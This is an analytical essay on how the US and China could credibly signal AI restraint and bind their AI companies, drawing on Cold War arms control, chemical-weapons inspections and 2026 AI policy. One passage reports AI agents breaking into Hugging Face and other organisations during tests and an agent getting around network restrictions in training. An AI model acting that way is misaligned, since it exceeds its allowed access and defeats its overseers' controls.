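Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is sincere, and the rival then does something that 90 percent of sincere governments would do but only 20 percent of insincere ones. The government's estimate that the rival is sincere rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, just enough for restraint. If 80 percent of insincere governments would also have done it, the estimate would rise only to 0.53. A more suspicious government that started at 0.20 would reach 0.53 after one strong signal and 0.84 after two, provided the second was new evidence.

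Bitter rivals probably need a series of signals, and each must be one that a government planning to cheat would avoid. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that reassurance is possible if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

It is hard to find a conciliatory step that only a sincere government would take, because an insincere one may gain more from persuading its rival to hold back. Suppose a step has a 70 percent chance of doing so. If a sincere government values joint restraint at 10, the step is worth 7 to it. If an insincere government values exploiting the rival at 15, the step is worth 10.5 to it. The insincere government would then be keener to take the step if both lost the same amount by taking it. But suppose the step is closing a military AI programme. The sincere government loses 4 by closing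 it, while the insincere one loses 12 because it was counting on the programme to get ahead. In that case, only the sincere government gains overall.

Scholars disagree about how often governments can find steps that credibly show an intention to hold back. Yoder and Haynes (2020) write that some realists think states must always assume the worst about each other, while others think a well-meaning state should be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be credible but not so much that sending it is too risky.

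### What Gorbachev gave up

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. That July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons in August, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished a run of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he let a private American group place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium, which ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

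At first the Soviet testing moratorium was a weak signal, because even an insincere government would have lost little by pausing when it had just finished testing. The signal became stronger as the months passed and the Soviet military went without tests. American officials wanted to test new weapons and would have refused a ban even with a partner they trusted, so their continued failure to respond doesn't prove they thought Gorbachev insincere.

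The INF Treaty of December 1987 was much more persuasive. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed eliminating the most important of these missiles in 1981, on terms many people thought he had designed for Moscow to reject. Gorbachev accepted the terms and dropped earlier demands about British and French missiles and American missile defences. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

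Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more missiles than the United States, but it kept thousands of long-range warheads that could reach the same European cities. Its acceptance of inspections was better evidence that it intended to hold back. Soviet governments had resisted on-site inspection for decades as a form of spying. The treaty let American inspectors visit missile bases at short notice, and a team of them lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors had a similar post in Utah. A government hiding forbidden missiles would have had far more to lose from those visits than an honest one.

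In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. These divisions would have been useful in a surprise attack on Western Europe, so a government planning one would have been very reluctant to withdraw them.

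### Who believed him, and why

Reagan was persuaded before the UN speech. In Moscow in the spring of 1988, he said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another time. Brent Scowcroft, the next president's national security adviser, had seen the same evidence and the troop cuts. But in January 1989 he said that the Cold War wasn't over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance.

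Scowcroft's caution was reasonable, since the Soviet economy was in trouble and even an insincere government might have cut its army to gain time to recover. But the cuts reduced the danger whatever the motive, because the Soviet Union would have needed time to restore the divisions. Many of the remaining doubters changed their minds only later in 1989, when Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

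In his Boston College dissertation, *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examines how American officials judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. He classifies five of their judgments as correct and four as incorrect.

| Kind of signal | Correct assessment | Incorrect assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | SALT I, SALT II | Proposal of May 1955 |
| Troop cuts | 1960, 1988 | 1956 |
| De-escalation | Helsinki Accords | Austrian State Treaty, Basic Principles Agreement |

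An official can assess a signal correctly by disbelieving it. Officials made mistakes about all three kinds of signal, which supports Bowen's view that a signal's cost doesn't by itself explain who believes it. They misjudged all three of the signals from 1955 and 1956, so American assumptions about Moscow in those years may also be part of the explanation.

Bowen thinks officials look at whether the foreign leader has risked his own political position, for example by acting against the interests of his army. A leader who has done so can't easily pass the consequences of failure on to his people. The 1988 troop cuts are a good example because they hurt a powerful institution at home. If Bowen is right, a personalist ruler will find it especially hard to show that he intends to hold back, because his political position is rarely at risk.

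Goldfien, in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), explains Gorbachev's success differently. He concludes that whether hawks or doves are better at ending a rivalry depends on whether they face voters. A democratic hawk has the advantage with voters that Nixon had in approaching China, while an autocratic dove can act on his wish to cooperate because he has less need to convince the public.

Goldfien finds this pairing in two cases, Reagan with Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Gorbachev replaced his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with a more cooperative one, without worrying about the public's reaction. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that the American people trusted him. Richard Nixon had made a similar point to Gorbachev in 1986, urging him to negotiate with Reagan and not wait for a softer president.

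Reagan tested a doubtful signal by negotiating. When Gorbachev proposed large nuclear reductions, some American officials wanted to call it a publicity stunt. Reagan preferred to welcome the goals and start negotiating the details. If it was a stunt, he wrote in his diary, "this will be revealed by them". He gave up little by talking, and the talks required Gorbachev either to offer specific concessions or to make excuses.

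Two successful pairs can't show how often such pairs fail, and Goldfien presents the pattern as a tendency. His account also seems to conflict with Bowen's. If Gorbachev was free to do as he liked, his signals involved little political risk and should have been less convincing. But he was probably safe only from voters, not from the party and the army, as hard-liners showed when they tried to overthrow him in 1991. Islamist soldiers had killed Sadat ten years earlier. An assessor should therefore ask which powerful people a conciliatory autocrat has angered and what they could do in response.

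Survey experiments with about 4,600 Americans in 2021 support the idea that foreigners trust doves more. Respondents read that a future Russian leader had closed some of his military bases in the Arctic, and said whether the United States should close some of its own. The leader was described either as a hawk who favoured military solutions or as a dove who favoured diplomacy. When the United States was the stronger side in the Arctic and Russia closed one base of seven, about 30 percent wanted to reciprocate if the leader was a hawk, compared with 46 percent if he was a dove. Closing more bases didn't significantly reduce this gap.

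When Russia was the stronger side, few respondents wanted to reciprocate a small gesture. Only 18 percent did when Russia closed one of its nine bases, compared with 44 percent when it closed seven, which left the United States ahead. If Chinese officials think the same way, they will ignore small American gestures on AI, because those would still leave China behind. This is a guess, since the respondents were ordinary Americans thinking about bases.

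Goldfien notes that Gorbachev's domestic reforms, glasnost (greater openness) and perestroika (economic restructuring), also did much for his reputation abroad. Their benefits didn't depend much on what the United States did, so he could start them before he trusted it. Disarming is much riskier, because a rival can take advantage of it. This is a reason for governments to begin reassuring rivals about AI with measures they would want anyway, such as tougher rules on how their own agencies test and use AI.

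### What the signals didn't cover

Gorbachev was sincere about missiles but not about every weapon. Biopreparat was still secretly developing biological weapons while inspectors moved into Votkinsk under the INF Treaty, and according to Ken Alibek, Gorbachev had approved its five-year plan. The treaty was therefore poor evidence of his honesty about other weapons. Similarly, a Chinese or American concession on civilian AI models would be poor evidence about a military project.

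Gorbachev's concessions also could not show what his successors would want. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this, but NATO later supported the accusation. Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019, having also objected that it left China free to build such missiles. Within three weeks, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

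### Libya and the promises of democracies

A government that disarms also needs some assurance about how others will treat it afterwards. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's personalist ruler, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with the United States and Britain. American aircraft soon flew out nuclear equipment and weapon designs. In return Western governments lifted sanctions, and George W. Bush said Libya could regain a secure and respected place in the world.

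In March 2011, during an uprising in Libya, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians from Gaddafi's army. The United States, France, Britain and others bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had persuaded Libya to disarm in order to attack it.

That accusation goes too far. Nobody had promised Gaddafi that he could attack Libyan cities, and his nuclear programme had been years away from producing a weapon. He had not disarmed completely either, since the government that replaced him found chemical shells he had never declared. But an autocrat deciding whether to give up a capability will notice that Gaddafi made a deal with Western governments and was later overthrown after they bombed his forces. None of the Western leaders who ordered the bombing had made the 2003 bargain, and many people in their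 countries would have criticised them for standing by. Public pressure can make a democracy's threats believable, but it may also push its leaders to act against a ruler whom earlier leaders had reassured.

China has nuclear weapons, so its leaders are in no danger of Gaddafi's fate, but they might reasonably fear that AI restraint would leave their country permanently behind and that a later US president would use the American lead to demand more. Libya's bargain was also unbalanced, because Gaddafi handed over equipment he could not get back in exchange for relations the West could break off in a day. An AI agreement should exchange like for like, for instance by pausing a training run in each country for the same period, so that neither side gives up something permanent for something temporary.

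### What an American slowdown would reveal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the theory to AI and adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs continue over time, such as those of a system that tracks how data centres use their chips. A government pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, as it might with research that makes AI models easier to understand.

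Instalment costs are a good way to signal AI restraint, because rivals can keep checking whether the government is still bearing them. A slowdown is one example, and like the Soviet test moratorium, it should become more convincing the longer it lasts.

The usual objection to an American slowdown, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, is that China wouldn't slow down too, and an authoritarian government would build the most powerful technology in history. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, disputed this in December 2026. It estimated that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if Chinese companies couldn't follow behind American ones. It calls this practice "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers copy methods that American companies have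 already proved, and buy training material after its price has fallen.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what American companies can use, such as computing power or AI systems that automate research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step forward in capability takes several times more compute than the last. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. If that ratio gives them a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds equally to the lead, halving American compute would shorten it by a little over three months.

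In the other case, companies keep developing models but test them for longer before releasing them. Suppose that learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies wait six months longer to release them. Chinese developers would get those models to learn from six months later, so the real gap between the two countries might stay the same or even grow.

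These estimates are uncertain and depend on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. If the estimates are roughly right, an American slowdown is safer than its critics fear but less convincing to Beijing. A government that wanted to dominate AI could also delay releases to preserve its lead, so American companies keeping their best models to themselves would look to Chinese officials more like hoarding than restraint.

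The table gives rough judgements of how well different American actions would separate a sincere government from a cheat.

| American action | What a cheat would lose | Value as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| A speech promising restraint | Almost nothing | Very low |
| Longer testing before release | Some revenue, perhaps none of its lead | Low |
| A compute cap on companies only | Commercial progress, while secret projects continue | Moderate |
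| A cap that includes military projects, with Chinese inspectors | The advantage it wanted, and its secrecy | High |

The most convincing actions are also the most dangerous to take alone. Washington could start with a cap on companies for a fixed period, say publicly what it expects from Beijing in return, and extend the cap to military projects only after China responds. A voluntary pause by companies would reveal much less about the government's intentions.

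So far, American talk of slowing down has not reassured Chinese commentators. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development but also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report, relays comments made to the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the paper that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Both outlets have political reasons to publish this view, and Chinese officials may privately think otherwise. But a proposal that combines American restraint with stronger limits on China is easy to read that way.

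### Chip controls as a signal

The American government took a much more tangible step on 15 November, when it released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. On the same day the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. Tseng reports in the Epoch Times that the declaration refers to "hostile actors" without naming China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" over AI. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

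The rule could hurt Chinese AI companies. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's computing supply and smuggled chips another fifth. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with the Chinese company Moonshot said that losing all its foreign computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Larger companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are better protected because they are believed to have stockpiled Nvidia chips.

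The rule costs American chip sellers and their customers money, so it is a costly signal that Washington is serious about staying ahead. It reveals less about what Washington would do with its lead, because a government that wanted to dominate China would impose it, but so might one that only feared Chinese military AI and would gladly accept a joint cap.

Even so, the rule could make a later offer of restraint harder to believe. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington is sincere, and that 70 percent of sincere American governments and 95 percent of insincere ones would have issued the rule. After seeing the rule, Beijing would lower its estimate to 42 percent. The strong signal in the earlier example, which raised an estimate from 50 percent to 82, would then raise Beijing's estimate only to 77, below the threshold of 80.

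Chip controls also change what each side risks. A larger lead makes restraint safer for the United States. If it would lose 10 instead of 20 from a Chinese breach, it could hold back with 67 percent confidence that China would comply, instead of 80 percent. But China would be further behind and might lose 30 if the United States cheated, which would raise the confidence it needs to 86 percent. American officials could sincerely believe that the controls had made an agreement easier while Chinese officials were becoming less willing to sign one.

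Loosening the controls wouldn't automatically reassure Beijing either. Washington has approved sales to China of the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, but Beijing has in effect blocked the imports to help its own chipmakers. The sales would also have earned money for an American company, so approving them was weak evidence of American intentions.

The new rule could still be useful in a negotiation. VOA reports that some of the foreign data centres already serving Chinese companies will need American permission to continue after 17 February 2027, and that the Commerce Department will decide case by case. Washington could offer temporary permits if China took a step it would avoid if it planned to cheat, such as letting inspectors into a large government data centre, and could let the permits lapse if the visits stopped. This would be a more realistic first step for two governments that trust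 each other so little, because each would risk only a few months of computing or secrecy.

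## Whether a government can commit its AI companies

Companies own most of the computers that a cap on training would cover, and a promise between two governments doesn't by itself bind those companies. Arms control has seldom had this problem, because most treaties limit weapons that armies own. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened private factories to OPCW inspectors.

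### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The convention covers private companies because some ingredients of chemical weapons also have industrial uses. American chemical companies once opposed such limits, and in the 1960s they lobbied for more spending on chemical warfare. By the time the Senate considered the convention in 1997, their main trade association had supported it for more than a decade. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that the association had 193 member companies, with over 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals. Drug makers and biotechnology companies also wanted the Senate to approve the convention.

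Reputation was one reason. The public associated the industry with Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and with the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Chemical weapons were also a small part of the companies' business, so giving them up cost little. In 1990, companies refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for new nerve gas weapons.

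The industry also had a say in the terms. Its representatives helped with the negotiations, and a plant hosted a trial inspection. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so American exporters would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. The industry estimated the possible loss at $600 million a year.

Some businesses disagreed. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of an April 1997 Senate hearing, lists two opponents as witnesses, the owner of a California manufacturing company and the head of a business council, alongside the chemical manufacturers' president. According to FAS's *Main Positions and Issues*, opponents thought the convention might affect 7,700 companies, while supporters put the number at about 2,000. Opponents also feared industrial espionage and thought the paperwork would burden small manufacturers most.

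AI companies also have a reputation to repair, but a compute cap would restrict the product they sell, and the chemical companies faced no comparable restriction. The trade rule is the part of the precedent most worth copying. If companies in non-member countries lost access to advanced chips or to customers in member countries, they would have a commercial reason to want their government to join and stay.

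### Search warrants for foreign inspectors

After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that opened private plants to inspection, and commercial inspections began only in 2000. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects, and an inspector from The Hague could hardly have greater rights.

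Under the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, the government must first ask a plant's owner for consent to an inspection, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue one if the government shows that the convention covers the plant and that the inspection stays within certain limits. Most types of plant are limited to one routine inspection a year, and there is also a national limit of 20 for plants handling the less dangerous chemicals.

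A challenge inspection, the short-notice visit that another country can demand, is harder to arrange. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe someone has broken the law. An AI agreement would need inspections of undeclared sites on suspicion alone, and American courts might not allow that without the owner's consent. Congress could try to make consent a condition of a licence to run a large data centre, but in the 1998 act it barred the government from requiring companies to waive constitutional rights in exchange for contracts.

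Congress also protected trade secrets. Inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. A company that presents initial evidence that inspectors leaked its secrets can sue the US government, which must disprove the claim. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that applies the convention to companies, still lists protecting business information among its aims. A similar law for AI would have to treat research data differently, because inspectors would need training logs and experiment records as evidence.

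Two of the exemptions went well beyond protecting companies. The president can refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. Critics warned that other governments would copy both. If China adopted an AI treaty with the same national security exemption, Xi Jinping could lawfully keep inspectors out of the data centres they most wanted to see.

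### The inspections Washington rejected

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not support the draft even with changes. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed that summer.

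USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, which kept changing. Mahley argued that visits to a small sample would catch hardly any cheats and would expose secrets. A competitor could work out how large a market a company expected just from its factory's total capacity, and a company that covered up its equipment might look guilty. He also worried about American research on defences against biological weapons, the most extensive of any country in the talks.

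Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the rejection a huge mistake. The protocol might have failed even with US support, because some governments were holding out for an end to export controls. But concern about commercial secrecy clearly influenced the US decision. The drug makers' association that had backed the chemical treaty opposed routine visits under the biological one, where its members had more to lose.

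Data centres large enough for frontier training resemble chemical plants because they are few, expensive and easy to recognise, while research on better algorithms resembles biology. Mahley's case against the protocol is therefore a weak argument against a compute cap but a strong one against a ban on AI research. If inspectors could see how AI companies train their models, the companies would still behave more like the drug makers, because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

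### What binds American companies

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into other systems.

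Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves. None of the four layers limits how much compute a company may use. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the largest American data centres, did not sign.

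State law is binding but narrow. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). New York's law will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Many other state laws deal with particular uses of AI. Illinois, for example, restricts it in hiring and therapy, which would not help enforce a compute cap.

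US states also can't speak for the country abroad or regulate classified federal projects. Congress could override their AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A Chinese negotiator should therefore treat state laws as a source of information about American companies but give them little weight as a guarantee.

The companies' own promises are easier to change. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy under which it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful, which is the same problem Gan's model describes for countries. SB 53 was already in force, but it allows a company to rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.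 The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for deceiving consumers, but openly changing a policy is not deception.

Companies did stop some work that summer. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused most remaining work in which its most capable models use tools.

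These pauses are good evidence that a developer can halt training quickly, but poor evidence that it would accept a long halt imposed by a treaty. Each company had its own fault to fix, chose when to stop, and could decide when to restart.

### Eighteen days in June

The government can also stop a company, at least for a while. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

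Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

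Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its new model to partners the administration approved, although no formal order required it.

A Chinese official could learn from this that Washington can take an American model off the market in an afternoon. He would also have noticed that it singled out one company, kept its evidence private and reversed itself in eighteen days. A power the president can use and drop so freely is useful in an emergency but does little to make a long-term promise credible.

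### What a president could order, and what courts could stop

The June order rested on export law. As Just Security notes, Commerce has often used private letters to tell American companies that they need a licence to sell chip-making equipment to China. It is much less clear that answering a foreigner's question is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts it, because users never receive the model's weights or code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone didn't count as releasing a technology. The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But its own rules exempt machine-readable software from the restriction on foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, before the order ended.

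A compute cap would strain these powers further, because a training run in Texas by American engineers exports nothing. A president without a new law would have to choose from the following:

| Power | What it could do | Weakness for a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Block foreign access to models, including by foreign staff | Domestic training is not an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Many training runs involve none, and Congress exempted "informational materials" |
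| Defense Production Act | Demand information and direct supplies for national defence | Congress wrote it to get goods made, not to stop them |
| Federal contracts | Refuse to buy from a company that exceeds the cap | The company may prefer to lose the contract |

Joe Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act. A president might interpret the Act broadly enough to direct data-centre capacity away from a forbidden run, but no court has approved such a use.

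Courts have stopped presidents who acted without authority from Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked that authority. In February 2026 it ruled that the emergency economic powers law did not let Donald Trump impose tariffs. A promise to a foreign government doesn't supply the authority either. In 2005 George W. Bush tried to make Texas courts obey an international ruling about foreign prisoners, and the Supreme Court held three years later that he couldn't do so under a treaty that Congress had not turned into domestic law.

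Even a statute may cover less than its text suggests. Federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, reasoning that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. An AI statute would need to define "training run" carefully, or companies would argue that their runs fell outside the definition.

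If a judge suspends a cap for six months while the parties argue, the company can finish training even if it later loses the case. Congress could require the run to stop during the lawsuit and promise compensation if the government lost. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a proper licensing framework for frontier models. Days before the letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary use. Under such a law, the United States would take longer to impose restraint, but others would find that restraint much easier to believe.

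### How Beijing gives a company an order

No Chinese court is likely to block an order from the party leadership, and officials have many ways to deliver one. The Cyberspace Administration, which registers chatbots before companies offer them to the public, can suspend a service. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever there are at least three members, and the large technology companies have party committees. State-linked investors have bought stakes of about 1 percent in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board.

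China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret. Chinese law also forbids companies from handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without permission. An AI treaty would have to override rules like these before a Chinese engineer could safely answer an inspector's questions.

It is hard to tell how much party committees or small shareholdings influence research. Executives probably pay more attention to how regulators have punished other companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. In July 2021 regulators ordered Chinese app stores to remove the app of Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it sold shares in New York despite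 officials' concerns. They later fined Didi about $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53.

### Where Beijing's control runs out

These were famous companies that Beijing was watching closely. The ban on bitcoin mining, which also uses buildings full of specialised computers, is a better guide to how Beijing might enforce a compute cap. The central government began closing the mines in May 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to zero in July but had returned to more than a fifth by September. The estimate relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, but it suggests that many had continued in secret.

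Some officials had helped the cryptocurrency miners. Xiao Yi, the party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and guaranteed its electricity. At one stage the company used about a tenth of the city's power. A court sentenced Xiao to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. The punishment was severe, but it came after the mine had run for years, and a forbidden AI model might take only six months to build.

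Local governments have similar reasons to protect AI companies, since many have invested in them or built data centres for them. Beijing may also lack a full list of the country's chips, because smugglers and their customers have strong reasons to hide theirs. But a frontier training run needs a larger and better connected cluster than a bitcoin mine does, so it should be harder to hide from a national government that is looking for it.

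Commercial rivalry also makes companies' obedience less reliable. In May 2025 regulators summoned China's main food-delivery companies and told them to compete fairly, but the price war continued through the summer. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how Chinese regulators leave technology companies alone for years and then crack down too hard. Lower officials wait for a signal from the top, then compete to act on it. China might therefore enforce an AI pledge strictly while Xi was paying attention and loosely afterwards.

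The companies have made safety promises of their own. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about them. The text has no penalties. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed the international commitments in Seoul that May, which called for each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index still found no published framework from Zhipu. China's government doesn't seem to have objected, though several Western signatories were also slow to publish theirs.

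Foreign safety institutes usually deal with the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research bodies that Chinese researchers presented in Paris in February 2025. Several of its members are close to the government. The association can speak for Chinese experts abroad and carry messages home, but it has no power to inspect or punish a company, so its signature on an agreement would not commit any developer of frontier models.

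### The same power can order a breach

A government that can make companies obey a cap can usually also make them help it break the cap in secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere Chinese government could get its companies to comply 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one could get secret help equally often. American companies are harder to command. Suppose a sincere American government succeeds 70 percent of the time, and an insincere one gets secret help 30 percent of the time. The chance that the cap holds is then:

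| Chance the government is sincere | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% |

Control over companies makes a government more reliable if it is trusted, but more dangerous if it is not. In this example, Chinese control is an advantage only if Beijing is more than 75 percent likely to be sincere. Someone who already thinks China is sincere can reasonably find the party's power over companies reassuring, while someone who doesn't has reason to insist on inspections because of that power.

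American companies have a mixed record of resisting their government. Anthropic is suing the Pentagon, which moved in March to label it a supply-chain risk after they failed to agree on a contract. After the attacks of September 2001, however, major telephone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without the usual court orders, and Congress later protected them from lawsuits. Qwest refused to hand over its customers' records, but the public learned of the surveillance programme only in December 2005, from the *New York Times*. Yahoo fought a surveillance order in 2007, lost in a secret court and could not publish the details until 2014.

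The table also leaves out that Washington needs every company to comply to keep a cap, but needs only one company's help to cheat. If five companies each independently had a 30 percent chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one would agree would be 83 percent. Using 83 percent instead of 30 percent lowers the American figure in the first row from 70 percent to 43 percent, below China's.

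The 43 percent is probably too low, because people at every company that refuses will know about the request. Security clearances may forbid them to talk to the press, but they can complain to members of Congress, and their company has a commercial interest in stopping a rival's secret project. A Chinese executive who received such a request would have nobody comparable to tell. An American government that wanted to cheat would therefore approach only the company most likely to agree, so an assessor should look hardest at companies that depend on military contracts.

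### Questions to ask of any pledge

When a government says that its companies will comply, an assessor can ask which firms it means, what law obliges them, what penalty they face and who checks. The answers for some existing arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | Which firms | Law | Penalty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention in the US | Those handling listed chemicals | Federal statute | Fines, and prison for making weapons | OPCW inspectors |
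| White House Accord | Six signatories | None | None | An auditor, with no common method |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | State statute | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| Chinese registration | Those offering AI services to the public | National regulations | Fines or suspension | Cyberspace Administration |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Seventeen signatories | None | None | Nobody outside the companies |

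Only the chemical treaty gives foreigners a role in checking compliance. A compute cap should cover cloud providers and military contractors as well as famous developers, and if a company sells or rents out its chips, the duty should pass to whoever receives them. The penalty has to exceed what the company would gain from a better model, so a fixed fine of a million dollars would be too small. A percentage of revenue would be better, and losing access to chips better still. Inspectors should not depend on the company, or on officials who want it to win, for money or promotion.

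Another test is whether the government has ever punished a company it wanted to succeed. China punished Didi, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. But neither government believed at the time that it needed the company in order to stay ahead of the other in a race.

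## What checks on computing power can replace, and what they cannot

A government that doubts whether its rival's companies will obey a compute cap can ask to check their chips. If the checks were good enough, it would matter much less who could punish the rival's leader or how much the country published. Researchers have proposed several designs since 2024. None could verify a full cap today, and the parts closest to ready depend on people who can speak more freely in some countries than in others.

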